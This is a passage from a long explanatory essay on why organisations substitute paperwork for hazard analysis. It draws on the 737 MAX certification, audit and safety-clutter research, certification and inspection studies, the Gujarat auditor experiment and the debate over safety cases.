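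Delegation can work if the delegated staff are free to speak. At Boeing, the review team found procedures that discouraged them from contacting the FAA directly, and signs of undue pressure on them. According to the House committee, one of them raised concerns inside the company in 2016 about repeated MCAS activations and faulty sensor readings, which later brought down both aircraft. These concerns did not reach the FAA. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2021) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

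In WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, summed up the aircraft as "compliant and not safe", which slightly overstates its compliance. An alert that should have told crews when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet, although the FAA had certified it as a standard feature. Boeing never assessed MCAS against a regulation on equipment that flight crews use. The review team also could not determine how the autopilot met one of its requirements.

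The team also objected to how Boeing calculated the risk of an MCAS failure in rarer flight conditions. Boeing rated such a failure as "hazardous", for which the permitted probability was one in ten million. It multiplied the probability of the failure by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in those conditions, so the system needed a failure probability of only one in ten thousand to qualify. The team believed the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation.

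Even so, the assumption about pilots explains the crashes better than any of these lapses, and it followed accepted guidance. That guidance was inadequate because following it did not ensure that the hazard was under control, and out of date because research had already shown that pilots were slower than it assumed. The review's chairman, Christopher Hart, wrote that "compliance with every applicable regulation and standard does not necessarily ensure safety", but he also credited the same process with a major part in aviation's exemplary record. The committee's Democrats went further, concluding that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed. Its Republicans rejected this and pointed to changes already under way, Rappler reported.

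### Where better compliance would have been enough

Better compliance would probably have saved most of the people who died in Karachi. Engineers have known for more than a century that people need unlocked exits, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's article makes the same point about the safety regulations that already applied. The factory needed someone to enforce those regulations on an ordinary working day.

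The engineers at Brumadinho also needed no new hazard analysis to raise the alarm, because they had already done the calculation. If TÜV SÜD had applied the customary threshold, it would have refused the declaration. Although the dam would have been no stronger, Vale and the regulator would have had a reason to move people out of the mud's path while engineers worked on the dam.

Grenfell falls in between. Honest manufacturers would have warned buyers about the folded panels, and that warning might have kept the panels off the tower. But anyone who relied on Class 0 in good faith could still have built a dangerous wall from different products. To prevent that, somebody had to test how the whole wall would burn.

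For the 737 MAX, stricter enforcement would have fixed the sensor alert and forced Boeing to redo some paperwork, but it would not have changed the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing could have tested that assumption without much difficulty by feeding a false sensor reading into the simulator, letting all the alarms sound, and timing airline pilots who did not know what was coming. After the crashes, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers account for every alert that a failure can set off. The inspector general recommended updating the rule for changed products to cover new technology in old designs, and still lists that recommendation as open.

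## Why do organisations put paperwork in place of hazard analysis?

The simple checks that Boeing and the writers of the Nimrod safety case left out would have cost little compared with the documents they did produce. Researchers have several explanations for why organisations favour paperwork over such checks, and few of them assume laziness or dishonesty. The sociologist Barry Turner offered an early one in 1978. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher at Griffith University in Australia, summarises Turner's view as the idea that disasters have administrative origins, because the processes meant to control risk can also let it grow unnoticed.

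### Work that an auditor can check

In 1994 Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, described an "audit explosion". Governments had passed responsibilities to companies and public bodies, and wanted assurance that those bodies were meeting them. But auditors can't watch most of the work and may not understand it, so they check the organisation's own system of controls, which they can do only if that system leaves records. Power argued that organisations respond by reorganising the work into standard tasks that somebody can count and sign for, and give less attention to anything that doesn't fit.

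In the office building, the best protection against smoke might be a caretaker who removes the wedges that hold the fire doors open every morning. An auditor can't see that work afterwards but can see a sheet on which every tenant has signed "I have read the fire door policy", so a manager preparing for an audit will probably think of the sheet first.

Størkersen, Thorvaldsen and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in Norwegian coastal shipping and fish farming. The rules there set goals, and each company must run a safety management system that suits its own operations and document it so that auditors can check it. These two requirements conflict because a short manual written for one small cargo vessel may look incomplete to an auditor who has never been aboard. The rules also don't specify how much documentation is enough, so neither the auditor nor the owner knows when a manual is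 complete.

Many shipowners buy a ready-made manual whose seller guarantees that it will satisfy auditors. It covers every eventuality, and some of its procedures don't fit the vessel. A chief officer on a fish-feed carrier compared this to taking apples to school to please the teacher when "you're not getting full yourself". Governments adopted goal-setting rules partly to simplify regulation, but companies then wrote much of the excess paperwork themselves, in far more detail than any government had imposed.

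The crew still has to sail the ship, so they produce reports and checklists for auditors but rely on experience to do the job, and they write little of that down. A cargo captain admitted to reporting "what we know our parents want to hear". Some captains handle all the paperwork themselves so that their crews can concentrate. Størkersen later invented the word "auditism" for workplaces where the idea of an audit shapes how people organise, perform and talk about their work. The interviews are good evidence that seafarers experience their work this way, but they can't show that the paperwork caused accidents.

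Audits can also miss hazards because of what they examine. After a major accident, investigators look at the technology, the barriers, the operators' working conditions and the dealings between companies. In 2004, French authorities asked why nobody did this before accidents. Le Coze and Dupré (2012) answer that audits examine an organisation's formal structure, while accidents come from interactions among all these things. They also cite Chaplin and Hale's study of a safety rating system at a petrochemical company. Chaplin and Hale were fairly positive about the system, but thought it suited organisations already used to paperwork and would probably work less well where people constantly have to improvise.

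### Protection from blame

Christopher Hood, a political scientist, argued that people in organisations often care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit. Procedures help them avoid blame, because fault is harder to place when somebody followed a procedure than when a manager used judgement and got it wrong. The operational manager of a Norwegian fish farm similarly said that "one gets hung" if something goes wrong in a task with no procedure.

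Adding a procedure takes a manager little effort and offers some protection, but most of the burden falls on the people who are supposed to read it. HindSight (2017), a magazine on air traffic safety, published figures from Carl Horsley, an intensive care doctor whose organisation had 2,184 policies, procedures and guidelines. Of these, about 610 were out of date, and about 400 had been opened fewer than five times, including by the people who wrote them. According to Horsley, people write such documents to satisfy outside agencies, and after an incident the organisation can say "yes, we had a policy for that".

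Power has written about the same habit in risk management. A risk register lists an organisation's risks, with an owner and a remedy for each. *Artefacts of risk management*, in Risk & Regulation, describes how organisations use such lists both to manage risks and to account for them to others. Accounting for risks can distract people from managing them, because they write each entry with some future inquiry in mind.

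A real hazard analysis protects a manager much less than paperwork does, and it can even be used against them. TEPCO's 2008 simulations were an honest attempt to estimate a possible tsunami, and after the accident they helped prosecutors and shareholders argue that its executives had been warned. A generic manual can't be used this way because it contains no bad news about the plant. Probably the most damaging effect of blame is that it gives people a reason to write more and to avoid looking too closely at the system.

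However, the protection may be weaker than managers hope. If a company buys procedures that don't fit its ships and everyone aboard ignores them, a court could treat the manual as evidence against the company.

### Visible structures as proof

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to laws against discrimination. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without explaining in detail what an employer had to do. Employers created equal opportunity offices, written policies and internal complaint procedures. These were visible signs of good faith, and some of them worked, but an employer could have all of them and still discriminate.

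Edelman and colleagues studied federal rulings from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated such structures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, often without asking whether the structures worked. Employers had thus helped to define compliance. The law was ambiguous, so companies invented a response, which spread until it looked like normal practice, and judges then took normal practice as the legal standard.

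Edelman's evidence is about employment law, so it doesn't show that safety regulators or courts behave the same way. But goal-setting safety rules are also ambiguous, and a regulator may likewise find it much easier to confirm that a company has a safety committee than to judge what the committee achieves. The owners of the Karachi factory hoped for this kind of deference when their lawyer cited its certificate after the fire.

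Safety documents can also have a symbolic use inside a project. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022), in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, suggest that some exist to get work past an organisational block, such as a contract that forbids a builder to start without a safety plan. Once the plan exists, the builder may start, even if nobody has changed how the job will be done. The paper is theoretical, so it offers a plausible mechanism but does not measure how common it is.

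### Confidence that does not depend on the system

In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) use the term "probative blindness" for what happens when safety activities provide assurance even where it is unwarranted. They find it in accounts of past accidents and in everyday safety work. For an activity to have this effect, it must make people more confident, and it must be likely to give much the same result whether the system is dangerous or safe. Paperwork that nobody believes meets only the second condition, so it wastes time but doesn't mislead anyone.

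An activity that meets both conditions is probatively blind: its likelihood ratio is about 1, but people become more confident anyway.

David Provan, a safety consultant and Griffith University researcher, describes a mine where workers had to fill in a small risk-assessment card before each job (*Safety clutter and what to do about it*, a 2020 talk for the Queensland regulator). Managers told him the cards worked well, because people completed hundreds of them every day. Provan asked to see the last month's cards, and when they went through all 8,000 or so, they found two that named a hazard.

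The same worker had written both cards, on consecutive days, about the same broken machine, and had left the job alone each day. On the third day the machine was still broken but the job could not wait, so the worker did it and went back to ticking the boxes. If even one job in a hundred had a hazard worth writing down, about 80 cards should have mentioned one. The full box reassured the managers, but it would have looked almost the same at a much more dangerous mine. This is one consultant's story about one site, and Provan's firm sells advice on such matters, but anyone with a box of cards can easily repeat the test.

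A number can produce the same effect. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any given flight at about 1 in 100,000. At that rate, the agency could have launched one every day for 270 years and expected to lose one. A NASA document defended using "engineering judgment" instead of calculated probabilities for crewed flights by citing the many missions that had succeeded.

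Feynman pointed out that if the chance of failure were as low as managers claimed, the record would show only perfect flights. If it were higher, troubles and near failures would appear first. Several flights had already shown such trouble when hot gas eroded the rubber seals in their booster rockets, and a seal of this kind later failed on Challenger. The flight record was good evidence of danger, but managers counted each safe landing as support for the figure they already had.

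More elaborate methods don't necessarily help. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (2017), Rae and Alexander note that analysts gain confidence in a risk estimate from consulting an expert, from consulting several, and from combining the answers with a formal technique. The estimate may not deserve that confidence, because experts who share the same wrong assumption will agree with each other, as Japan's tsunami planners did.

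### Why the forms pile up

Organisations keep too many forms, even if each had a good reason at first. In 2018, Rae and colleagues introduced the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but don't contribute to the safety of the work. By their account, as summarised by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues in *Safety clutter* (2026), clutter arises because organisations duplicate tasks, extend rules to places where the risk is absent, and specify simple precautions in too much detail.

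*Decluttering Safety* (Lim, Lingard and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 18 people from Australian construction firms, clients, unions and regulators. One union representative described 32-page method statements, the documents that explain how to do a risky job safely. An employers' representative said some were 60 to 90 pages long. Since nobody read them, companies added a short card for workers to fill in on the spot, but kept the long document. One contractor had four or five outside auditors review its system in a single year. Each had different ideas about what the system should contain, and the contractor kept rewriting it to suit them.

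Removing a task is much harder than adding one. After an accident, managers have to be seen to act, and a new requirement is the most visible thing they can do. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), a summary of work by Raheemy and colleagues, reports that firms often respond to a serious event with a blanket rule that applies well beyond the original situation. No comparable event prompts anyone to remove a rule. Anyone who proposes removing one risks seeming not to care about safety, and will be easy to blame if an accident follows, even an unrelated one.

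Organisations also keep some paperwork out of habit. One company required drivers to fill in a form with their route and planned breaks, and drivers went on filling it in after the company fitted its vehicles with equipment that showed their position in real time. Both Provan and a contractor interviewed by Lim and colleagues tell this story, possibly about the same company. When Provan asked why the form was still in use, the people he asked first said that managers needed to know where people were. After some discussion, they agreed that they probably didn't need the form.

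Clutter can displace hazard analysis because it takes up the same people's time and hides what is important. Suppose a fifth of the jobs on a site are dangerous enough to need a permit, but managers require one for every job. Supervisors now handle five times as many permits. They learn to get through them quickly, and a dangerous job gets the same few minutes as changing a light bulb. Provan has seen companies do this. However, Raheemy and colleagues accept that nobody has yet established a direct causal link between clutter and deaths or serious injuries.

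### Measures that become targets

A measure gets worse when it becomes a target if people can improve the number without improving what it stands for, and find that easier than making the real improvement. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is too strong. Aircraft designers have weight as a target, for example, and it is still a good measure.

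Injury records show how this happens:

recorded injuries = actual injuries × share that workers report

If a site has 20 injuries a year and workers report 90% of them, the record shows 18. As long as workers keep reporting 90%, a fall in recorded injuries means a fall in actual injuries. Suppose managers get a bonus for halving the recorded figure to 9. They can prevent ten of the injuries, or they can discourage reporting until workers report only 45% of the 20. Either way, the record shows 9. Discouraging reporting doesn't require anyone to falsify records, since a prize for the team with no injuries may be enough to make someone keep quiet about a cut hand.

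The same problem could occur with the cards at the mine. If managers count completed cards, workers can hand them in without assessing any risk. Provan describes people who fill in a week's worth on Sunday afternoon, leaving only the date and time blank.

An honest injury count can also mislead, because most recorded injuries are minor and have different causes from explosions or structural collapses. According to AIHS, using total injury rates to judge the risk of serious injury relies on assumptions the evidence doesn't support. When the Deepwater Horizon exploded, visiting managers were on board partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work for a day. That record was some evidence about the risk of slips and falls, but almost none about the pressure in the well.

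### What paperwork is good for

Some organisations should probably write less, but writing has uses that its critics tend to overlook. An engineer who has to write down why a hazard is under control must find a reason, and sometimes there isn't one. Records also remain available after the people who made them have left. The lack of a single clear description of MCAS was one of the problems with the 737 MAX.

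Written records can also protect people who raise problems. A spoken warning is easy to forget or deny, whereas investigators can find a dated memo, and managers have more reason to answer it. Goodin's *A Silent Safety Program* quotes the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. The board admired the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, whose leaders encourage minority opinions and "bad news", and insist that when nobody dissents, managers must do the critical examination themselves. It found that dissenting opinions had difficulty reaching the top at NASA. *When complicated governance meets complex reality* (2026) lists suppressed feedback and neglect of people's practical experience among the faults of Britain's Ajax armoured vehicle programme. A form for recording dissent would not have been enough at NASA or in the Ajax programme, but dissent is even easier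 to ignore when there is no record of it.

Proving safety to outsiders is also a legitimate purpose. Rae and Provan divide safety work into four kinds. *Smoke screen safety*, a blog post that rejects the scheme, lists them as affirming that safety matters, proving it to outsiders, setting and following rules, and changing the work environment. Only changing the work environment acts directly on a hazard, but regulators still need some proof of safety because they can't be on every ship.

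Whether paperwork is useful therefore seldom depends on the form itself. Raheemy and colleagues, who ran three focus groups and visited 11 building sites, distinguish "pure clutter", which has little value however people do it, from "conditional clutter", an otherwise useful task made wasteful by its design or use. Provan's example is again the risk-assessment card, which one worker fills in on Sunday, but another team uses to talk through the job before doing it differently.

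A useful hazard document sometimes contains bad news, and somebody changes the work because of it. A manager could check for this by asking to see the last ten risk assessments that stopped or altered a job. If nobody can find one, either the site is extraordinarily safe or the assessments aren't analysing the hazards. The Nimrod's list of open hazards contained bad news, but nobody acted on it. Records kept for rare events need a different test, because an emergency plan or an old design calculation may sit unopened for years and then be vital. The test for these is whether the right person could find, understand and trust them when they are needed.

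The research gives less guidance on what to remove. In *One size fits all?*, Størkersen, Antonsen and Kongsvik found that personal injuries fell but ship accidents rose in Norwegian passenger shipping while safety management rules were in force, which doesn't clearly support either side. In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020) complain that their field has few good studies of interventions, and Lim and colleagues warn that nobody has tested what happens when companies remove supposed clutter. Provan recommends stopping one activity at a time, as an experiment. Major accidents are too rare to show the effect, so the experimenters would have to measure something in the work itself, such as whether crews still notice a hazard that a supervisor has deliberately set up.

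## What do audits and certificates measurably achieve?

Audits, too, are hard to judge by the major accidents they prevent, but researchers can measure other results. Some studies only describe audits, for instance by counting what auditors ask companies to fix. Others try to estimate how an audit or certificate changed what would otherwise have happened. The descriptive studies are mostly discouraging, but the causal ones suggest that some checks reduce harm and that a lot depends on who pays the person doing the checking.

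### What auditors ask companies to fix

An audit usually ends with a list of corrective actions for the company to take. In *Audit masquerade* (2024), Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae classed 327 of these actions by whether they addressed hazards or paperwork. Bateman, editor of the magazine Safeguard, summarises the paper as finding that audits were poor at detecting the weak signals that warn of a disaster and served more as a source of comfort.

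A long list of paperwork faults doesn't prove that the auditor overlooked anything worse, because a site that controls its hazards well may have only faults such as unsigned forms left to find. Some paperwork faults are also serious. If the instructions for isolating a pump leave out a valve, correcting them could save a life. To show that auditors miss hazards, researchers have to look for hazards at the same sites by another method and compare the results.

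Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, searched 44 major accident reports for statements about what an audit could have done but didn't. They found nine kinds of failure and sorted them into four groups. In the first, audits misjudged how serious a threat was, and in the second, they failed to get anyone to act in time on a known problem that was getting worse. In the third, people were confused about what the audit was for and what it covered. In the fourth, auditors paid too little attention to critical hazards. They concentrated on documents, or missed the danger and praised the company's performance, which the researchers call "failing silently".

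These failures need different remedies. At one chemical plant, an internal audit and an outside team missed flaws in how the plant identified its hazards, and a major incident followed. At another site, managers did nothing about problems that studies had already reported to them. Better auditors might have helped at the chemical plant, but not at the second site.

The 44 accident reports are good evidence of how audits fail, but they can't show how often, because when an auditor finds a corroded pipe before it bursts, there is no accident to investigate. The investigators also knew that an accident had followed, which makes a missed warning look more obvious than it was.

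### Whether certified workplaces are safer

OHSAS 18001, since replaced by ISO 45001, was an international standard for managing health and safety at work. Like ISO's food safety standard, it covered the management system. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations*, point out that such standards require only certain processes and procedures, so it was unclear whether a certificate indicated a safer workplace. *The Future in Focus*, a podcast from LRQA, which sells certification, similarly admitted that there had been "surprisingly little objective evidence" of a benefit.

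Comparing injury rates at certified and uncertified workplaces can mislead us about whether certification prevents injuries. Suppose the certificate does nothing, and the workplaces that apply for it already have 4 injuries a year per 100 workers, while the rest have 5. The certified workplaces will have a 20% lower injury rate entirely because of who applied, which is called a selection effect.

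Viswanathan and colleagues combined confidential records from some of the world's largest certification companies with injury records from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek the certificate. According to Bureau Veritas, another certification company, each injury serious enough to keep someone off work was associated with 36% lower odds of adopting the standard.

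To separate this from any effect of the certificate, the researchers matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones of similar size in the same industry and followed both over the same period. In a hypothetical example, both groups start at 4 injuries per 100 workers. The uncertified group's rate later falls to 3.5 because the whole industry is getting safer, while the certified group's rate falls to 2.8. Only the difference between 3.5 and 2.8 counts as evidence for the certificate. That is a 20% reduction, which matches the study's actual result. BSI, which also sells certificates, reports that the reduction held for injuries of every severity.

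That last detail makes under-reporting a less likely explanation, because a broken leg is much harder to leave out of the record than a cut hand.

However, matching can't remove every difference. A company that seeks a certificate may have just appointed a manager who cares about safety. That manager would probably have prevented some injuries without the certificate, and the company's earlier injury records wouldn't show this difference. The 20% is therefore best read as the combined effect of the certificate and whatever led the company to seek it.

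How much this matters depends on how the certificate is used. A clothing buyer choosing between two factories needs to know only that certified workplaces are safer, not why. A government considering compulsory certification needs to know how certification itself affects safety, because once every company must have a certificate, it no longer identifies the companies that wanted one.

Even the buyer should be careful, because the kinds of firms that get certified differ from place to place. In Spain, certificates are more common in industries with worse accident records, perhaps because those industries are under more pressure to act. Among 5,147 Spanish firms, OHSAS 18001 certification was only loosely related to accident rates, but a simple comparison of certified and uncertified firms there could make a useful certificate look useless. Some workplaces also maintain a certified system while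 doing little in practice to prevent injuries, so the average result for certified workplaces is a poor guide to any one of them.

The evidence on ISO 45001 is weaker. *Enhancing OSH Performance* combines published company data from 100 organisations with survey answers from 151 people. Certified organisations had lower injury rates and fewer deaths, but they had chosen to be certified, so selection alone could explain the difference. The finding is consistent with the American result but adds little to it.

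### An experiment with who pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors comes from pollution audits in Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures what comes out of the chimneys and drains, and reports to the state regulator. On paper, the scheme had serious safeguards, since audit teams needed qualified engineers and scientists, could take on no more than 15 plants a year, and could lose their licence for a false report.

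*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system in which each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the samples. The regulator thought the reports useless and barely read them. The industry went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that nobody followed them up.

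The researchers took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, and assigned about half at random to a new system for two years. Random assignment deals with selection, because a coin toss doesn't favour factories with conscientious managers. Four things changed for the chosen plants:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
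- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to these back-checks earned more.

Near the end of the trial, the researchers also had the colleges check some plants under the old system without telling the auditors. This let them compare what the auditors reported with what was coming out of the plants.

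For suspended particles, a common air pollutant, auditors under the old system reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59% over it. Auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where the back-checks found only 19%. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one that passes without standing out.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80% across all pollutants. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new system than at one under the old, so better auditors can't explain the drop. The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution, and reported it accurately when they had an incentive to.

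### What a pass was worth

The back-checks in the Gujarat trial also make it possible to calculate the share of bad cases that pass, at least for pollution readings. This number is nearly always missing. The first two rows below use figures from Duflo and colleagues, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| | Factory chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
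| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Share of excessive readings that passed | At least 65% | At least 14% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | At most 1.5 | At most 7 |
| Chance that a reading that passed was within the limit | At most 66% | At most 92% |

Under the old system, 44.3% of readings were actually over the limit, and auditors passed at least 65% of these. That minimum assumes they passed every reading within the limit, in which case the over-limit readings they passed made up 28.8% of all readings. If they failed any readings within the limit, they must have passed even more that were over it.

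A pass under the old system was thus only slightly better evidence than a pass on the lenient check in the earlier hypothetical example, while a pass under the new system could be stronger evidence than one on the strict check. The auditors' qualifications and the legal limits were the same under both systems. Pollution varies from day to day, so a back-check ten days later is an imperfect guide to what the auditor should have found under either system.

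### Whether the factories became cleaner

Accurate reports are useful only if somebody acts on them. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The researchers had reason to think those readings were genuine, because the plants had long records of violations.

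The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Many plants were so far over the limit that they could improve greatly and still break the law. One measure of water pollution is how much oxygen the waste takes out of a river. The legal limit was 30 milligrams per litre, and plants whose waste got no further treatment averaged 191. A plant that cut this in half would still be at about three times the limit.

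The regulator's penalties probably explain why the dirtiest plants improved most. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% when a plant was more than ten times over. Once reports became accurate, the worst polluters had reason to fear these penalties, while the others could stay slightly over the limit as before. Judged by its compliance rate, the reform would have looked like a failure.

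Duflo and colleagues could not tell which of the four changes mattered most, because the chosen plants got all of them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but no control group had the other three changes without it. They also doubt that the parts would work well alone. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher pay and still file false reports. An auditor who faced back-checks but still depended on factories for work would have a reason to be lenient.

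Two years is also a short time, and the back-checkers might eventually start colluding with the auditors. Under either system, about 30% of plants filed no audit report in a typical year, and the worst polluters may have been among them. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, based on assumptions they call strong.

The trial supports the concern, raised by the cases of TÜV SÜD in Brazil and RINA in Pakistan, that who pays an auditor can affect its findings. It doesn't show that either company shaded its findings for money. Dam engineering differs from pollution sampling, and a large international certifier has more reputation to lose than a small firm in Surat. But in every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the organisation under audit hired its own auditor.

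### Random inspections in California

California's workplace safety regulator chooses some of its inspections at random from workplaces in dangerous industries. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 workplaces inspected this way with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. The researchers found no sign that inspected companies lost sales or jobs.

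This result is more reliable than the 20% for certificates because the regulator, not the company, decided who got a visit. But a government inspector comes uninvited, looks at the workplace and can impose a fine, whereas a certification auditor has an appointment with a customer. Much of the benefit of inspections may come from that authority. The smaller figure for inspections also doesn't prove that certificates work better. A certified company maintains its system for years, while many of the inspected workplaces had only one visit, and some of the 20% may still reflect which companies choose to get certified.

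Neither figure is evidence that checking is useless. Cutting injuries by a tenth across every dangerous workplace in a large state would keep many people from getting hurt.

### Injuries are common and disasters are rare

All of these causal studies are possible because they measure things that happen often. To reliably detect a 20% reduction, a study with two equal groups needs roughly 640 events in total. If 3 in every 100 workers are injured each year, a study with about 12,000 workers in each group would record that many injuries within a year.

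Suppose a country has 1,000 chemical plants, each of which would have a major accident about once in a thousand years. Half of them adopt a new kind of audit that prevents a fifth of those accidents. Researchers would have to wait about 700 years for enough accidents to confirm that the audit worked, and by then both the plants and the audit would be very different.

Researchers could count injuries instead of disasters if fewer injuries also meant fewer disasters. In a talk published by Safe Work Australia, the psychologist Patrick Hudson said that people in industry had hoped managing personal safety would also make the process safe. It didn't always, as the Deepwater Horizon disaster showed. A certificate that prevents a fifth of injuries may therefore do nothing about hazards such as a fuel leak beside a hot duct.

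The Gujarat method may carry over better than the Californian one because a back-check doesn't require an accident. A second team could redo a random sample of hazard analyses without seeing the first team's answers, then count the hazards that only one team found. On the Nimrod, a second team would very likely have discovered that the duct was hot throughout the flight. At Fukushima, it would have helped only if it could consider earthquakes outside the agreed list, because a team using that list would have left out the same earthquake as the first team.

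## Do safety cases prevent the problem or repeat it?

A safety case is meant to record the reasons behind a hazard analysis, which makes the analysis much easier for an independent team to check. In *Safety Cases*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Redmill (2014) recalls that in the 1980s safety cases were meant to answer three questions: what could go wrong, why won't it, and what if it did? An operator who only follows a standard can leave all three questions to the committee that wrote the standard.

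Kelly's *Introduction to Safety Cases* (2011) traces safety cases to disasters such as the Windscale nuclear accident of the 1950s and the Piper Alpha fire. The industries involved already had safety standards, but these were often prescriptive codes. According to AmSECT, a society for people who run heart-lung machines, the UK, Norway, Australia and New Zealand are among the countries that now require safety cases from operators of systems such as nuclear plants, public transport and defence equipment. In October 2023, after the Grenfell fire, the UK extended the requirement to high-rise residential buildings.

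Operators who must write a safety case have to state a claim about their own system and defend it. They can still cite a standard, but they have to explain what following it shows about that system. The Nimrod's safety case involved very little of this thinking, so requiring a safety case is not enough to ensure it.

### A safety case for a staircase

Suppose the owner of the office building has to write a safety case for the stairs. A small safety case might have a top claim, two sub-claims and some evidence.

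| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Top claim: if a fire starts on any floor, everyone can leave by the stairs before smoke fills them | The two sub-claims |
| Sub-claim 1: the stairs stay clear for at least 15 minutes after a fire starts | Tests with a smoke machine on every floor, on ordinary working mornings |
| Sub-claim 2: everyone is out within 6 minutes of the alarm | Timed drills without advance warning |

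Both sub-claims are about the building and the people in it, and either could be false. The test on the third floor would fail because of the wedge in the fire door. Once somebody removed the wedge, the next test might fail because of the cable hole above the ceiling, which no rule mentions.

Writing out the argument also exposes a gap that a critic could notice without knowing anything about fire doors. The 15 minutes are counted from the start of the fire and the 6 minutes from the alarm, so the top claim follows only if the alarm sounds within 9 minutes of the fire starting. The owner has given no evidence about the alarm.

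Suppose the smoke tests are expensive, and the owner's consultant replaces the first sub-claim with "all smoke hazards were managed under the fire door procedure". Inspection reports and a signed policy support this claim well, and it may be true. But it would be just as true with the wedge in the door, so it doesn't help to show that the stairs will stay clear. The new claim also omits the 15 minutes, and with them the calculation that showed why the alarm matters. The document still has a top claim, two sub-claims and evidence for each, so a reviewer who checks only for those will pass it.

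Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, proposes a rule that would prevent this substitution by separating the "risk argument" from "confidence arguments". Every claim in the risk argument must be about a property of the system or its parts and bear directly on the causes of a hazard. Claims about procedures or staff competence belong in a confidence argument, which gives reasons to trust a particular part of the risk argument. The inspection reports could then help show that the doors are still in the condition they were in when tested, but they could not replace the smoke tests. Hawkins finds that most safety cases mix the two kinds of argument, which makes the part about risk hard to find.

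### Looking for evidence that the answer is yes

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson uses the term only for an argument for why a system is safe. People writing such an argument tend to look for evidence that supports it and overlook evidence that doesn't, which is called confirmation bias. In the office building, an author looking for support would find years of passed inspections, and would be less likely than one looking for trouble to ask the third-floor staff how they move their boxes.

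According to Hawkins, Leveson also objects that engineers often write the safety case after finishing the design, when it can no longer influence the system, and often treat it as a paperwork exercise. Writing it late makes the bias worse, because any serious hazard they find by then could mean an expensive redesign.

Confirmation bias may spread to the regulator. In a mailing-list exchange with Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson as suggesting that regulators who read these arguments adopt the presenters' mindset instead of acting as adversaries. In *NYTimes*, a message in that exchange, Ladkin (2014) asked why the company engineers who act for the regulator in civil aviation don't suffer from confirmation bias too. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another message to the list, adds that some companies present the same case for the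 same equipment under both systems, and that its author has seen no systematic bias in how assessors approach safety cases.

Boeing's simulator test for the 737 MAX, which left out the distracting alarms, suggests that civil aviation does suffer from confirmation bias. Ladkin's comparison is therefore a good reason to doubt that the bias is unique to safety cases, but not a reason to think that safety cases avoid it. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce.

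Even some supporters of safety cases accept much of this criticism. In *Safety Cases*, a University of York paper, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they call the risk of confirmation bias a credible objection.

### Seven traps and a study of fallacies

Tim Kelly's research at York in the 1990s helped establish how engineers structure safety cases, so Kelly had little reason to want them to look bad. In a 2008 article, "Are Safety Cases Working?", Kelly described seven traps, which Haddon-Cave later recommended that nuclear engineers study:

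- **The apologetic safety case.** The authors explain away a known defect because a redesign would cost too much.
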